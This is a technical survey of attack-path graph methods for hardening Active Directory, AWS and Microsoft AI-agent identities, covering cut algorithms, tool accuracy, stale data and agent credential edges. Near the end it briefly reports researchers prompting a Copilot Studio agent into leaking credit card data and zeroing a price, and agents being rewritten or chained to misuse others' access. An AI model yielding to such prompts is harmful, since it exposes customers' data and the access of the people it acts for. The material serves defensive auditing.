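BloodHound's commercial version ranks edges by a choke-point score. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) describes the score, based on a patent. If an edge leads to a node that can reach the protected asset, its score is the number of nodes that can reach its source, including the source itself. M → A scores five, G → M scores four and U4 → A scores one. In this graph, the score equals the number of nodes that lose their route to D when an administrator removes the edge.

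The two numbers match only because no node has a second route. If members of G could also reset A's password, the graph would gain the edge G → A. M → A would still score five, but removing it would cut off only M, because the group and its users could still reach A through the new edge.

GoodHound and PlumHound, two open-source tools, instead count the shortest paths that cross each edge. That count is misleading here too. The shortest routes from G and its three users now cross G → A, but if an administrator removes that edge, all four can still take the route through M, so D's exposure stays at seven. Removing both M → A and G → A would reduce it to two, but a ranking of single edges doesn't show this.

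Choke-point scores also tend to be highest near the target, because any node that can reach one edge on a path can reach the next edge too. A → D scores seven, and removing it would protect D completely, but A needs that access to run the domain. To be useful, a recommendation must be based on several edges together and exclude from the cuts any that the organization needs.

### Heat-ray's cuts

Heat-ray, the system that modeled identity snowballs, tried to do both. Dunagan and colleagues wanted to protect ordinary desktops as well as important servers, so they didn't give it a single target. Instead, it looked for a sparsest cut, a set of edges whose removal separates many pairs of machines at little cost. The best cut has the lowest value of

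cost of the edges removed ÷ number of pairs separated

Suppose that every node in the original eight-node network counts and every edge has weight one. Removing M → A separates ten pairs, because five nodes lose their routes to A and D. Removing G → M separates twelve, because four nodes lose their routes to M, A and D. G → M is therefore the sparsest cut, although removing M → A protects D better.

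Finding the exact sparsest cut is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Heat-ray approximates it by sampling up to 1,000 nodes and finding the shortest paths to and from each one. The more of these paths cross an edge, the greater the estimated benefit of cutting it. This took just under a minute on a graph with millions of edges.

Heat-ray starts by giving every edge the same removal cost. In each round, it proposes 900 changes, and an administrator can mark each one "should be cut", "should be kept" or "no opinion". Two-thirds of the proposals cover several edges at once, such as all of a group's administrative rights. If the administrator keeps an edge, Heat-ray infers that its removal cost exceeds the benefit of cutting it, and it infers the opposite if the administrator cuts the edge.

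A support vector machine, a standard method for learning to sort examples into two classes, then fits a cost formula to these answers. For each edge, the formula uses 12 counts of the accounts, groups and machines leading into and out of its two ends. Heat-ray uses the formula to estimate the cost of every edge, including those the administrator hasn't seen, and then looks for a new cut. In the trial, for example, it learned that removing administrative rights from a single account usually costs more than removing them from a group.

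### What fell by 96%

Dunagan and colleagues tested Heat-ray on 8.5 days of data from one organization in March 2007. The graph had 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups, joined by about 4.5 million edges. For each measurement, they picked 1,000 machines at random from those where someone had logged in, and counted how many other machines an intruder could reach from each.

An intruder could initially reach more than 1,000 other machines from 981 of the 1,000 starting machines. The number of such starting machines fell to 453 after one round of changes and to 41 after ten, a 96% reduction overall.

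That percentage counts starting points, so it doesn't mean that 96% of paths disappeared or that attacks became 96% less likely. It would include a machine whose blast radius fell from 1,100 machines to 900, but not one whose blast radius fell from 100,000 to 1,100. The result also assumes that the organization made every accepted change. The researchers accepted 1,745 of 9,000 proposals, following guidelines they had developed with administrators. Running Heat-ray and reviewing its proposals took less than three hours, but checking with everyone affected and making the changes would take longer.

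Dunagan and colleagues also tried simpler rules, each with as many proposals as Heat-ray had for that kind of change:

| Method | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that could still reach more than 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| No changes | 981 |
| Let powerful accounts log in to only one machine | More than 776 |
| Remove administrative rights from groups with many members and machines | More than 503 |
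| Both rules together | More than 240 |
| Heat-ray, ten rounds | 41 |

In the first two rounds, when the best cuts were obvious, a version of Heat-ray that gave every edge the same cost did almost as well as the version that learned. In the next six rounds, the number of dangerous starting machines it left was on average 21.4% higher. Learning helped, but most of Heat-ray's advantage over the simpler rules probably came from considering the whole graph.

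The graph ignored login times, so it could have exaggerated the original danger. Dunagan and colleagues checked this by assuming that tickets disappeared immediately after each login and that no login happened again after the 8.5 days. An intruder starting from the median machine could still take over more than 700 others within a day.

### Cutting on a limited budget

Many organizations couldn't make 1,745 changes. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) studies a defender who can cut only a fixed number of edges. An intruder starts from one of several entry accounts, chosen at random, and takes the shortest remaining path to a domain administrator. The defender tries to make that path as long as possible on average, or to leave the intruder no path at all.

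A computer can quickly find the smallest set of cuts that separates one account from one target. If the defender can't make that many cuts, choosing the ones that most lengthen the shortest path is NP-hard, even with a single entry account. A puzzle about friends illustrates why the problem is hard with several entry accounts.

Guo and colleagues use the clique problem in one of their proofs. This is the NP-hard problem of finding a given number of people in a group who are all friends with one another. In the attack graph, each person has an edge, and each pair of friends has an entry account with two equally short routes to the target, one through each friend's edge. To stop an intruder at that account, the defender must cut both edges. To protect six entry accounts with four cuts, the defender must therefore find four people who are all friends with one another.

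Choosing the best single cut each time can fail for the same reason. In one of their examples, three entry accounts lead to the same node, and two equally long routes continue from there to the administrator. A defender with two cuts could block both routes and stop all three accounts from reaching the administrator. But blocking only one route achieves nothing, so this greedy method cuts off two of the entry accounts instead, and the third can still reach the administrator.

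NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and Guo and colleagues argue that Active Directory graphs are easier for two reasons. The shortest attack paths tend to have only a few steps. Permissions tend to follow the organization chart, so the graph resembles a tree with some extra edges for exceptions.

Their first algorithm relies on short paths. It takes the shortest path from one entry account and either cuts one of its edges or gives up on protecting that account. It then does the same with the cuts and accounts that remain, until it has tried every combination. For paths of at most *l* edges, *b* cuts and *s* entry accounts, the number of combinations is

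lᵇ × C(b + s − 1, b)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. With paths of four edges, three cuts and two entry accounts, that makes 64 × 4 = 256 combinations, however large the graph is.

Another algorithm relies on the graph's resemblance to a tree. In a synthetic network with 500 computers, an intruder had more than one way toward the administrator at only 12 nodes. The algorithm tries each combination of choices the intruder could make at those nodes and works out which cuts would make those choices the intruder's best. It then keeps the set of cuts that leaves the intruder worst off.

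*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) proves that short attack paths alone don't make it easy to choose which edges to block. Its algorithms shrink the graph by simplifying stretches where the intruder has no choice of route, which lets them handle synthetic graphs with tens of thousands of nodes.

The 2021 paper tested ten cuts and five entry accounts on a synthetic graph of 5,997 nodes and 18,795 edges, assuming that an intruder fails at each edge 5% of the time. The best plan left the intruder with an average 30.8% chance of success, compared with 48.3% for the greedy method. The greedy method found the best plan in one of ten trials. Removing four nodes to eliminate cycles made the graph very close to a tree, and the greedy method then found the best plan every time.

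Both papers used synthetic graphs because organizations keep their real ones secret. Real graphs may be less like trees, since an account in Heat-ray's data belonged to about 40 groups on average. Many of those memberships may not lead to an administrator, so the part of the graph that does could still be tree-like, but neither paper tested this.

### Asking about a whole path

If an administrator can refuse any proposed cut, some paths may stay open. In Ngo's method, the administrator instead sees a complete path from low-privilege accounts to the most powerful ones and chooses which of its edges to remove. The process repeats until no path remains or the number of proposals reaches a limit.

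Ngo compared this with an earlier method that asks about one edge at a time. Each method had 512 trials on three synthetic graphs, each with 10,070 nodes and about 48,000 edges. The table shows how many trials cut every path:

| Graph | One edge at a time, 5 proposals | Whole paths, 5 proposals | One edge at a time, 10 proposals | Whole paths, 10 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 128 | 278 | 144 | 459 |
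| G8 | 96 | 419 | 96 | 504 |
| G9 | 96 | 339 | 96 | 487 |

Part of this advantage comes from the rules of the simulation. With Ngo's method, the simulated administrators had to remove one edge from every path, even if the organization needed every edge on it, while with the earlier method they could refuse.

Ngo also compared ways of choosing the next path, using 13 synthetic graphs and a real directory with 125,444 nodes and 1,195,432 edges. The most elaborate method Ngo recommends looks up to four proposals ahead. A simpler one proposes the path whose answer should eliminate the most remaining paths. On the four smallest graphs, where Ngo could calculate the best possible result, every method came within 0.005 proposals of it. The look-ahead method ranked best on average across the larger graphs, but its biggest improvement over the simpler method was from 4.33 proposals to 3.90.

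On the real directory, with a limit of 30 proposals, the look-ahead method needed an average of 18.56 proposals and the simpler method needed 18.84. Restricting the simpler method to shortest paths lowered its average to 18.54. Eight well-chosen cuts would have separated the two ends, so the administrator's choice of edges mattered far more than the method of selecting paths.

If an organization can't remove an edge, it can place a honeypot, a decoy that exposes intruders, on a node along the route. Ngo tested ten honeypots on a synthetic graph of 3,123 nodes against intruders who could recognize and avoid them. The best placement left 60.6% of entry nodes with an open route, compared with 77.4% for a greedy placement. On a graph of 137,315 nodes, ten honeypots closed off none of the entry nodes.

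Placements also become less effective as people log in and out. On another synthetic graph, where login edges came and went at random, a plan based on one snapshot left 97.2% of entry nodes with an open route. A plan based on 50 snapshots left 88.9%, which Ngo estimated was the lowest possible.

### Counting paths and counting steps

The number of paths can grow much faster than the network. If every node has an edge to every other, the number of paths that visit all the nodes is 6 for three nodes, 120 for five and 3,628,800 for ten. SpecterOps' *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) applies these figures too broadly, to any "strongly connected" graph, a term that requires only that every node can reach every other. A one-way ring of ten nodes is strongly connected but has only ten paths that visit all its nodes.

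Real networks have fewer edges than that, but counting paths can still be misleading. Suppose G administers ten machines instead of one, and A has logged in to all of them. U1 then has ten paths to D. If A's credentials disappear from nine machines, U1 loses 90% of those paths but can still take over the domain.

Exposure can mislead too. In the same example, D's exposure falls from 16 to 7, but all nine nodes that lost their routes are machines, and every user can still reach D. An auditor worried about stolen passwords should count users separately. The vendor SpecterOps says its customers often reduced the exposure of Tier Zero, the accounts and systems that control everything else, by more than 30% in the first 30 days, but the meaning of that figure depends on which nodes SpecterOps counted.

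The shortest path isn't always the easiest one either. A group membership and a password reset each count as one step, though the reset is riskier for an intruder. In their 2022 paper, Guo and colleagues give every edge a failure rate, *f*, and multiply the chances of success along a path. Suppose U4's reset of A's password works only one time in five and every other edge works nine times in ten:

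U4 → A → D: 0.2 × 0.9 = 18%

U1 → G → M → A → D: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66%

The route from U1 has twice as many steps but is more than three times as likely to succeed. To find the path most likely to succeed, a computer can give each edge a length of −ln(1 − f). Logarithms turn multiplying the steps' chances of success into addition, so the path with the smallest total length has the highest chance of success. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard search for graphs whose edges have different lengths, can then find that path.

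The answer depends on the failure rates, which Guo and colleagues assumed rather than measured. Multiplying them also treats the steps as independent, but if A reports the unexpected password reset, the security team may block the intruder's later steps too.

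## Missing edges, stale data and false paths

The searches and measurements described so far depend on the graph matching the network. The graph can be wrong in three ways. An edge may be missing because the tool does not model that relation or cannot collect the data for it. A relation may have changed since the snapshot. The graph may also contain a false path, a route that looks usable but would fail if an intruder tried it.

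### Relations the graph lacks

Datadog Security Labs, which publishes the catalog of AWS escalation routes, found that 27 of the 65 routes then listed (42%) could not be detected by any open-source tool it evaluated. One reason is that small variations on a known route often go undocumented. For example, researchers had described how someone who can pass a role to CloudFormation can create a stack that uses it, but they hadn't described the same method with StackSets, which create stacks in several accounts at once.

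A tool can also model a relation but fail to collect it. BloodHound's collector can query a Windows machine for the users connected to it over the network, and infer from their addresses where they are logged in. Compass Security tested this query from an ordinary account in 2021. It worked on Windows Server 2016 but not on Server 2019 or 2022, and stopped working on Windows 10 between versions 1703 and 1709. Even where it works, it misses anyone who has no connection to the machines the collector queries. A more reliable query lists a machine's logged-in users directly, but it generally needs administrative access.

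An attack-path graph tends to lose edges when data about permissions is missing, and to gain false ones when data about restrictions is missing. For example, AWSHound can run without reading an organization's policies, which only restrict what its accounts may do. According to SpecterOps, the user still gets a graph, but without those restrictions. Some of its edges may then represent requests that AWS would refuse.

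### Relations that have changed

Session edges go out of date fastest. SpecterOps warns that they show only the sessions present at collection, and that a user may have logged out before an intruder arrives. It adds that people tend to use the same machines, so an intruder may only have to check again later.

Suppose that Sync, the account with replication rights in the help-desk example, logs in to the server FILES for one hour a week and leaves no credentials behind. A week has 168 hours, so a snapshot taken at a random moment shows the session with probability

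1/168 ≈ 0.6%

The other 99.4% of snapshots show no path from Omar to the domain, although he would wait less than a week for one. Taking more snapshots helps slowly. The chance that at least one of *n* random snapshots shows the session is 1 − (167/168)ⁿ, which is about 4% for seven snapshots and passes 50% only at 117. A regular schedule can be worse than a random one. If the collector runs at two o'clock every morning and Sync logs in on Tuesday afternoons, no snapshot will include the session.

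Heat-ray avoided this problem by combining all the logins from about a week. Its 8.5 days of test data would include any weekly login, but a login that happens once every 30 days would have about a 28% chance (8.5/30) of appearing.

The other data that Dunagan and colleagues used could be out of date too, because the system checked each machine's list of administrators only periodically and read the members of each group when it loaded the data. A compromised machine could also give false information about who administered it. The administrators who reviewed Heat-ray's proposals confirmed that the edges they removed had existed, but their review couldn't reveal missing edges.

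BloodHound's commercial version combines repeated snapshots. By default, it keeps a session edge for three days after last seeing the session, according to SpecterOps' *Data retention*. The edge stays during that time even if later collections don't find the session, because it is supposed to represent a pattern of behavior. If the collector ran every hour, Sync's edge would be in the graph for about 72 of the week's 168 hours, or 43% of the time. Keeping session edges for seven days would leave it there permanently, along with many edges for sessions that won't happen again.

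Other data lasts seven days by default, so that one failed collection doesn't erase part of the network from the graph. For a deleted account, the seven days start only when Active Directory's recycle bin discards it, normally after 180 days, so the account can stay in the graph for 187 days. In the free version of BloodHound, users generally have to delete old session edges themselves. Before April 2026, when SpecterOps added an option to delete only those edges, they had to clear the whole graph to do this.

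### Routes that would fail

Citrix sells software that gives employees remote Windows desktops through a central service. To connect directly to a machine that provides these desktops, an ordinary user needs the usual remote desktop permissions and must also belong to a local group called Direct Access Users. SpecterOps says that BloodHound Enterprise has a setting that adds this condition to prevent false CanRDP edges. If a company uses Citrix and leaves the setting off, its graph may show people taking over sessions on machines they can't connect to directly.

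Here the tool's developers know the condition and can check it. Many other conditions depend on facts that no collector could gather, such as which network an intruder will connect from. A tool has to treat those conditions as met, treat them as unmet, or let its user decide.

AWSHound resolves unknown conditions in the attacker's favor, according to SpecterOps. This makes false paths more likely but missing edges less likely. For example, it keeps a permission that applies only on the office network, because it can't rule out that the intruder will be there. It ignores a denial that applies only outside that network, because it can't confirm that the denial will apply.

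When AWSHound can't collect an encryption key's policy, it does the opposite and draws no edge to the key. This risks missing real edges rather than adding false ones, but the damage is limited because AWSHound's paths never continue beyond a key.

BloodHound's extension for AI agents in Entra, Microsoft's cloud directory, also omits relations it can't confirm. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, lists several of them, including the sharing of stored connections and permission to run certain automated workflows. Shamir argues that a graph is useful only if its makers can defend the meaning of each edge.

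The code documentation for MSSQLHound, the SQL Server collector, lists six kinds of edge as "possible (not guaranteed)", including links between servers and several kinds of stored credential (pkg.go.dev's *bloodhound*, 2026). A path search follows these edges by default, but a user can turn them off. An auditor can search with and without them, and any path that disappears when they are off relies on at least one edge that needs checking.

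### Which mistake costs more

An intruder needs only one path that works. Following a false path wastes time and may set off an alarm, so a graph that leaves out doubtful edges suits an intruder, provided it still contains a working path. A defender has to close every path, and nobody will review a path that the graph doesn't show, so a missing edge usually does a defender more harm than a false one.

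Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* describes a professional tester making the same distinction. The tester prefers PMapper and AWSPX, another graph tool, for reaching a specific goal in a client's AWS account, because both check more of the conditions a route depends on. The tester uses Cloudsplaining and Pacu, which match permissions against lists of known attacks, to find as many potential routes as possible, including some that don't work yet.

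By this reasoning, AWSHound's treatment of conditions suits defenders and the Entra extension's omissions suit attackers, although SpecterOps sells the extension to defenders. Omitting those relations is still reasonable where findings go straight to a team that will remove permissions, because staff who keep breaking working systems to close paths that don't exist will soon stop acting on the reports. But defenders then need the list of omitted relations as much as the graph, and have to review those relations some other way.

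### Why a clean result proves little

A search that finds no path shows only that the graph contains none. If an intruder has just one route, a single missing edge along it is enough for the search to miss it. Longer routes are more likely to be missed. If a graph contained 90% of real edges and its gaps were independent, it would contain all five edges of a given five-step route only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

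An auditor has to check what data went into the graph before relying on a search that finds no path. AWSHound skips any account in an organization that it can't access, and records this only in its log. It also collects data on storage buckets only if the user asks for it, so a search may find no path to a bucket just because that data wasn't collected.

Even a graph that included every known relation would leave out those nobody has discovered yet, such as the Windows delegation route before 2019.

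### How often the tools are wrong

Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, measured how many privilege escalations three AWS tools missed. They compared these tools with their own, which uses 219 templates for the ways permissions can pass from one identity to another. They derived the templates from a review of more than 14,000 AWS operations. The table shows the share of escalations each tool missed:

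| Test set | PMapper | Pacu | Cloudsplaining | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 synthetic configurations | 12% | 20% | 26% | 0% |
| 31 public test cases | 29% | 32% | 39% | 0% |
| 2 real configurations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The real configurations came from a cloud security startup and contained routes of at least five steps. They show that the older tools can miss long routes, but two cases are too few to estimate how often. Hu and Khurshid generated the synthetic configurations with a language model, which they instructed to use documented attack techniques, and checked the results by hand. TAC's perfect score is therefore good evidence that it covers documented techniques, but weaker evidence that it covers unpublished ones.

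Every configuration in these tests contained a real escalation, so the results don't include a rate of false alarms. Hu and Khurshid say that all four tools have perfect precision, meaning that everything they report is real. Bishop Fox had found otherwise in 2021, when it examined how tools handle routes that look open but aren't:

| Reason the route fails | PMapper | AWSPX | Cloudsplaining | Pacu |
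|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same policy also denies the action | Handled | Not handled | Handled | Handled |
| Another policy denies the action | Handled | Not handled | Not handled | Handled |
| The permission covers only harmless resources | Handled | Handled | Not handled | Not handled |
| No suitable role trusts the AWS service | Handled | Handled | Not handled | Not handled |
| A condition can never be met | Not handled | Not handled | Not handled | Not handled |

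One test for the last row used a permission that applied only to credentials issued before 2020, which nobody could still have. These results are for 2021 versions, and nobody counted how often such cases occur in real accounts.

Rates of missed routes also depend heavily on who does the scoring. On the same collection of test cases, Bishop Fox credited PMapper with 22 of 31 known techniques, while Unit 42 got 24 from a slightly later version. haitmg.pl's benchmark *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (April 2026) used the same version as Unit 42 but credited it with only 14 of 32 cases from that collection. The benchmark searched each tool's output for the names of the test cases, and it warns that this method makes errors.

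That author also wrote cloud-audit, one of the five scanners in the benchmark. Cloud-audit found 53 of the 57 routes, but the author discloses that 25 of the 57 came from its own catalog. Of the other 32, cloud-audit found 28 and a scanner called Prowler found 31. No tool found all 57.

Two of cloud-audit's four misses may not be errors. In both, a principal could give a role more permissions but had no permission to assume it. By design, cloud-audit ignores such cases because the principal can't use the role. The benchmark still counts them as missed routes, though a stricter test would count reporting them as false alarms.

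### Deciding which edges to check first

Developers can reduce false paths by testing each kind of edge. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* describes how Datadog built a working example of every route in its catalog to avoid publishing false ones. This confirms that a route can work, but an auditor still has to check whether it works in a particular company. Each check takes time, and a large graph may have thousands of doubtful edges.

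Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Limited Query Graph Connectivity Test*, study how to choose the checks. They had in mind an administrator deciding which edges can safely be removed, but the mathematics is the same if the question is whether an edge works. Each edge is either on or off, and only a check reveals which. The checking stops in one of three cases:

- The edges known to be on form a complete path from the start to the target.
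- The edges known to be off block every path.
- The number of checks reaches a limit set in advance.

The aim is to make the average number of checks as small as possible. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether Omar can reach a server, and the graph shows two routes:

Omar → server (edge *a*)

Omar → Dana → server (edges *b* and *c*)

Each edge has a 50% chance of working. The best plan is to check *a* first. If it works, Omar can reach the server and the auditor is finished. If it doesn't, the auditor checks *b*. If *b* fails too, both routes are closed. If *b* works, the answer depends on *c*. The auditor always makes the first check, makes the second half the time and makes the third a quarter of the time:

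1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75 checks on average

Starting with *b* would take an average of 2.25, because neither answer could settle the question by itself.

Finding the best plan for a large graph is extremely hard in general, but a simple rule from earlier research gives a plan close to the best one. The auditor finds the possible path with the fewest unchecked edges, and the smallest group of unchecked edges that would block every path if they all failed. Every possible path includes at least one edge from that group, so the auditor checks an edge that the path and the group share. The result either confirms one edge of the path or rules out one edge of the group. In the example, the path is *a* and the group is *a* with either *b* or *c*, so the rule also starts with *a*.

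On four synthetic Active Directory graphs with between 5,359 and 45,781 edges, the rule needed an average of 1.9 to 4.1 checks, with a limit of ten. Guo and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning and other elaborate methods, but none did better on these graphs.

These averages assume that every edge has a 50% chance of working and that the edges are independent. In a real company, one firewall rule might disable hundreds of edges at once, so it would make sense to check that rule before any single edge. Even when a group of failed edges blocks the paths in the graph, an intruder could still get through using an edge that the graph is missing.

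Hu and Khurshid use a similar method for customers who don't want to hand over their whole AWS configuration. The customer chooses which users, roles and services to disclose, then answers the program's questions one at a time. Each question is about whether one of these has a particular permission, and the customer may refuse to answer. A neural network trained on 2,000 other configurations selects each question.

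In tests with simulated customers, the program missed 57% of the escalations in the 500 synthetic configurations when it could ask ten questions, and 27% when it could ask 100. A version that chose its questions at random missed more than 93% even with 100 questions. When the trained program did find an escalation within the 100-question limit, it needed an average of 19 questions.

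## Which identity acts when an agent is invoked

The language model in an AI agent calls tools, which are programs that read data or take actions. When a tool contacts a database or another service, that service checks the permissions of the account the tool signed in with. Often that account doesn't belong to the person using the agent.

To show who can reach what through an agent, a graph needs several kinds of node:

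- **Users:** people who can invoke, edit or own an agent.
- **Agents:** each with its own instructions and settings.
- **Tools:** the programs an agent can call.
- **Credentials:** the passwords, tokens and stored connections that tools use to sign in.
- **Workflows:** fixed sequences of steps that an agent can start, sometimes with credentials of their own.
- **Data:** the files, databases and other resources at the end of a path.

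BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* lists similar parts and adds channels, such as Teams or Slack, where people talk to the agent. Channels help determine who can invoke an agent, and so where an attack path can begin.

### Three identities in one call

Suppose Dana builds an agent called Helper in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents with little or no programming. Helper answers staff questions using files in Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Ravi, who works in sales, asks it something. Ravi invoked the agent and Dana configured it, but Azure checks only the identity whose credentials the tool uses:

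| Credentials the tool uses | Whose permissions Azure checks | What Ravi gains |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | Ravi's | No access he lacked before |
| The maker's | Dana's | Whatever the tool can do with Dana's access |
| The agent's own | Helper's | Whatever the tool can do with Helper's access |

Microsoft says that an agent works "on behalf of" a user when it uses the credentials of whoever invokes it. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber describes such agents as assistive agents, which carry out tasks for a signed-in user. The other two arrangements need an acts-as edge from the agent to the identity whose credentials it uses.

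An auditor can't assume that Copilot Studio's defaults avoid this and has to check the credential setting for each tool. Microsoft (2026) states that tools use the end user's credentials by default, but also that certain tools default to the maker's. BeyondTrust found that Copilot Studio often preselects the maker's credentials.

### BloodHound's edges for Microsoft agents

In July 2026, SpecterOps announced an extension that adds Microsoft's agent platforms to BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial version. It initially SpecterOps' *Bring attack path visibility to AWS and Agentic AI* offered this to customers through a beta program. Shamir describes these relations:

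| Relation | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | User | Agent |
| Ownership | User | Agent or blueprint |
| AZAgent_ActsAs | Agent | Identity whose credentials it uses |
| Use of a flow | Agent | Automated workflow |
| Delegation between flows | Flow | Child flow |
| Blueprint control | Blueprint | Agent identities |
| Identity mapping | Agent identity | Its existing account in the Entra graph |

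A blueprint is a template that holds the credentials for a set of agent accounts. The last relation lets a search continue from an agent into the rest of the company's cloud.

BloodHound already had an edge like AZAgent_ActsAs for ordinary applications, called AZRunsAs. SpecterOps draws it from an application to the account the application runs as, because whoever controls the application can use that account. With agents, many more people may be able to start the path, since companies build agents for their staff to talk to.

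### An employee with no rights in Azure

Dana shares Helper with the whole company and connects its file tool with her credentials, so the tool can open any Azure file she can. She needs access to the payroll files for her work. Ravi has no permissions in Azure.

Ravi → Helper → Dana → payroll files

1. **Ravi → Helper (invocation).** Ravi is allowed to send Helper requests.
2. **Helper → Dana (AZAgent_ActsAs).** Helper's tool signs in to Azure as Dana.
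3. **Dana → payroll files.** Azure lets Dana's account read them.

If Ravi asks for a payroll file and Helper calls the tool, Azure receives a request from Dana's account and allows it. An auditor who reviews Ravi's Azure permissions will find nothing to remove. The company could close the path by limiting who can use Helper, changing its credentials or reducing Dana's access.

Now suppose that Dana also turns off Helper's sign-in requirement, so that anyone with the link can use it:

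anyone with the link → Helper → Dana → payroll files

A company may have good reasons to run a public agent, and some agents need a privileged account. Shamir argues that the danger comes from combining the two, and that the combination is easy to miss when different teams review each setting. The security of Dana's account now depends on an agent that strangers can instruct.

The usual measure of exposure can understate public access. Sharing Helper with 2,000 employees could add 2,000 nodes to the payroll files' exposure, while opening it to the public might add only one if the graph uses a single node for all anonymous callers.

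Microsoft describes a similar help-desk agent that is connected to a company database and that people can use without signing in, and warns that such agents are common. It says Copilot Studio recommends sign-in by default and shows a warning to makers who turn it off. Administrators can also forbid unauthenticated agents.

Microsoft has added a control that blocks maker-provided credentials too. itelio reproduced two Microsoft notices about it. The general release date was October 30, 2025 in the earlier notice and August 25, 2026 in the later one. According to both, the restriction would be off by default. Turning it on switches every tool in the affected environment to the end user's credentials immediately, according to Microsoft's documentation. Helper's edge to Dana would disappear, and Ravi would have to sign in to Azure as himself. But agents that run on a schedule would fail because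 no user would be there to sign in.

### How much an invoker gets

Ravi never receives Dana's password, and he arguably gets only what Helper's tools and instructions permit. Microsoft's *Configuring end user authentication* recommended using the maker's credentials for low-risk tasks, such as finding a support team's phone number. If Helper's tool could only look up that number, Ravi would get nothing else, but a path search that continued through Dana would wrongly count everything she can reach as reachable by him.

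The objection is right about tools. Ravi's reach through Helper can't exceed

what Helper's tools can request ∩ what Dana may do

where ∩ means the actions that appear in both sets. Suppose Dana can read 40 folders and the tool accepts only three folder names, all among those 40. The acts-as edge suggests that Ravi can reach 40 folders, but he can reach three. If the tool accepts any name, he can reach all 40.

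Instructions are a much weaker limit, because the model may not follow them. Tenable researchers built a travel-booking agent in Copilot Studio and gave it fake customer data. With a few simple prompts, they obtained the customers' credit card information and reduced the price of a trip to $0. An auditor can rely on a restriction that the tool's code enforces, but should assume that the model will make any call the tool allows. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the result is a partially behavioral bound, with the tool's code as the known behavior.

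For someone who can only invoke Helper, an edge from each tool to the resources it can reach would therefore be more accurate than an edge to Dana. An auditor can still use AZAgent_ActsAs to identify whose permissions to check, but if a path includes that edge, the auditor needs to check the tools before reporting that Ravi can do everything Dana can.

### Why editing is stronger

Suppose Helper's tool can read only one harmless folder, and Mei is a co-author of the agent. Ravi is limited to that folder, but Mei can change the tool's settings to include the payroll files while Helper still signs in as Dana. She can also rewrite the instructions so that Helper does something Dana never intended whenever a colleague uses it.

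Mei → Helper is a write-then-execute edge, much like Dana's control of the Lambda function that ran as Backup. An editor chooses what the agent does with someone else's access, while an invoker can use only the tools the agent already has. Still, Mei gains access only to the services that Dana has connected. A connection to Azure files wouldn't let her read Dana's email.

Editors remain a risk after an agent switches to end-user credentials. If Mei changes Helper and the finance director then uses it, it runs with the director's access. Blocking maker credentials removes the standing edge to Dana, but an editor may still gain the access of each person who uses the agent.

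Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports that Copilot Studio failed to log certain changes to agents' sharing, authentication, logging and publication from at least August 29 to September 25, 2025. Microsoft rated the problem important and fixed it by October 5, but by March 2026 two of the four affected event types were again sometimes missing from the logs. An auditor who relied on those logs to update a graph could miss the change that made an agent public.

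### Flows and agents that call others

Power Automate, another Microsoft product, runs automated workflows called flows. A flow can sign in to services through stored connections, and it can start other flows. Suppose Helper starts a flow that records support tickets, which in turn starts a payroll flow connected as Backup:

Ravi → Helper → ticket flow → payroll flow → Backup

The payroll service checks Backup's permissions, so Ravi's identity may not affect the final decision. As with tools, what Ravi gains depends on what each flow accepts. A payroll flow that only adds a fixed travel allowance gives him much less than one that makes any change he describes.

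Agents can also call one another. eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* reports research by Zenity Labs on Connected Agents, a Copilot Studio feature that was on by default for new agents. The feature makes an agent's knowledge, tools and topics available to every other agent in the same environment, and Copilot Studio had no built-in way to list which agents had connected.

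If an environment has 20 agents with the feature on, each can call the other 19, which makes 380 possible edges. One public agent among them could let strangers reach the rest. Zenity Labs advises companies to treat any agent with the feature enabled as open to anonymous users on the internet. That is a safe assumption for an audit, though a stranger still needs a public agent that actually makes the call.

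### One blueprint, many identities

An agent that works overnight needs credentials of its own. Microsoft provides them through Entra Agent ID, which Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains in terms of four objects:

- **Blueprint:** the template, which holds the credentials for all its agents.
- **Blueprint principal:** the blueprint's local account in each tenant, an organization's separate directory in Entra.
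- **Agent identity:** an account that an agent uses, with its own permissions.
- **Agent user:** an optional user account for an agent that needs, for example, a mailbox.

An agent identity has no password. To act as one, a program uses the blueprint's credential to obtain a token for that identity, then exchanges it for a token that the target service accepts. Anyone who can add a credential to the blueprint can do the same for every agent identity under it:

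blueprint owner → blueprint → agent identities → cloud resources

An ordinary Entra application has one account per tenant, but a blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities per tenant, each with an agent user. Together with the blueprint principal, that makes up to 501 accounts behind one set of credentials.

Compass Security (2026) tested who could take control of these objects. It made about 460 attempts using different roles, permissions and relationships, and 60 succeeded. Blueprint owners and holders of the Agent ID Administrator or AI Administrator role could make every change tested on a blueprint, including adding credentials, which confirms the path above.

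The tests also ruled out some edges an auditor might expect. A sponsor, the person responsible for an agent, could add other sponsors but had no other technical control. Application Administrators, who manage ordinary Entra applications, couldn't control agent objects, so a tool that reused its rules for ordinary applications would draw false paths from them.

Microsoft limits which permissions an agent identity may hold, but the limits leave gaps. Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions, and Microsoft blocked 97. One of those 97 lets its holder change any application in the tenant, but Microsoft allowed a similar permission that lets an agent add credentials to applications and so take them over.

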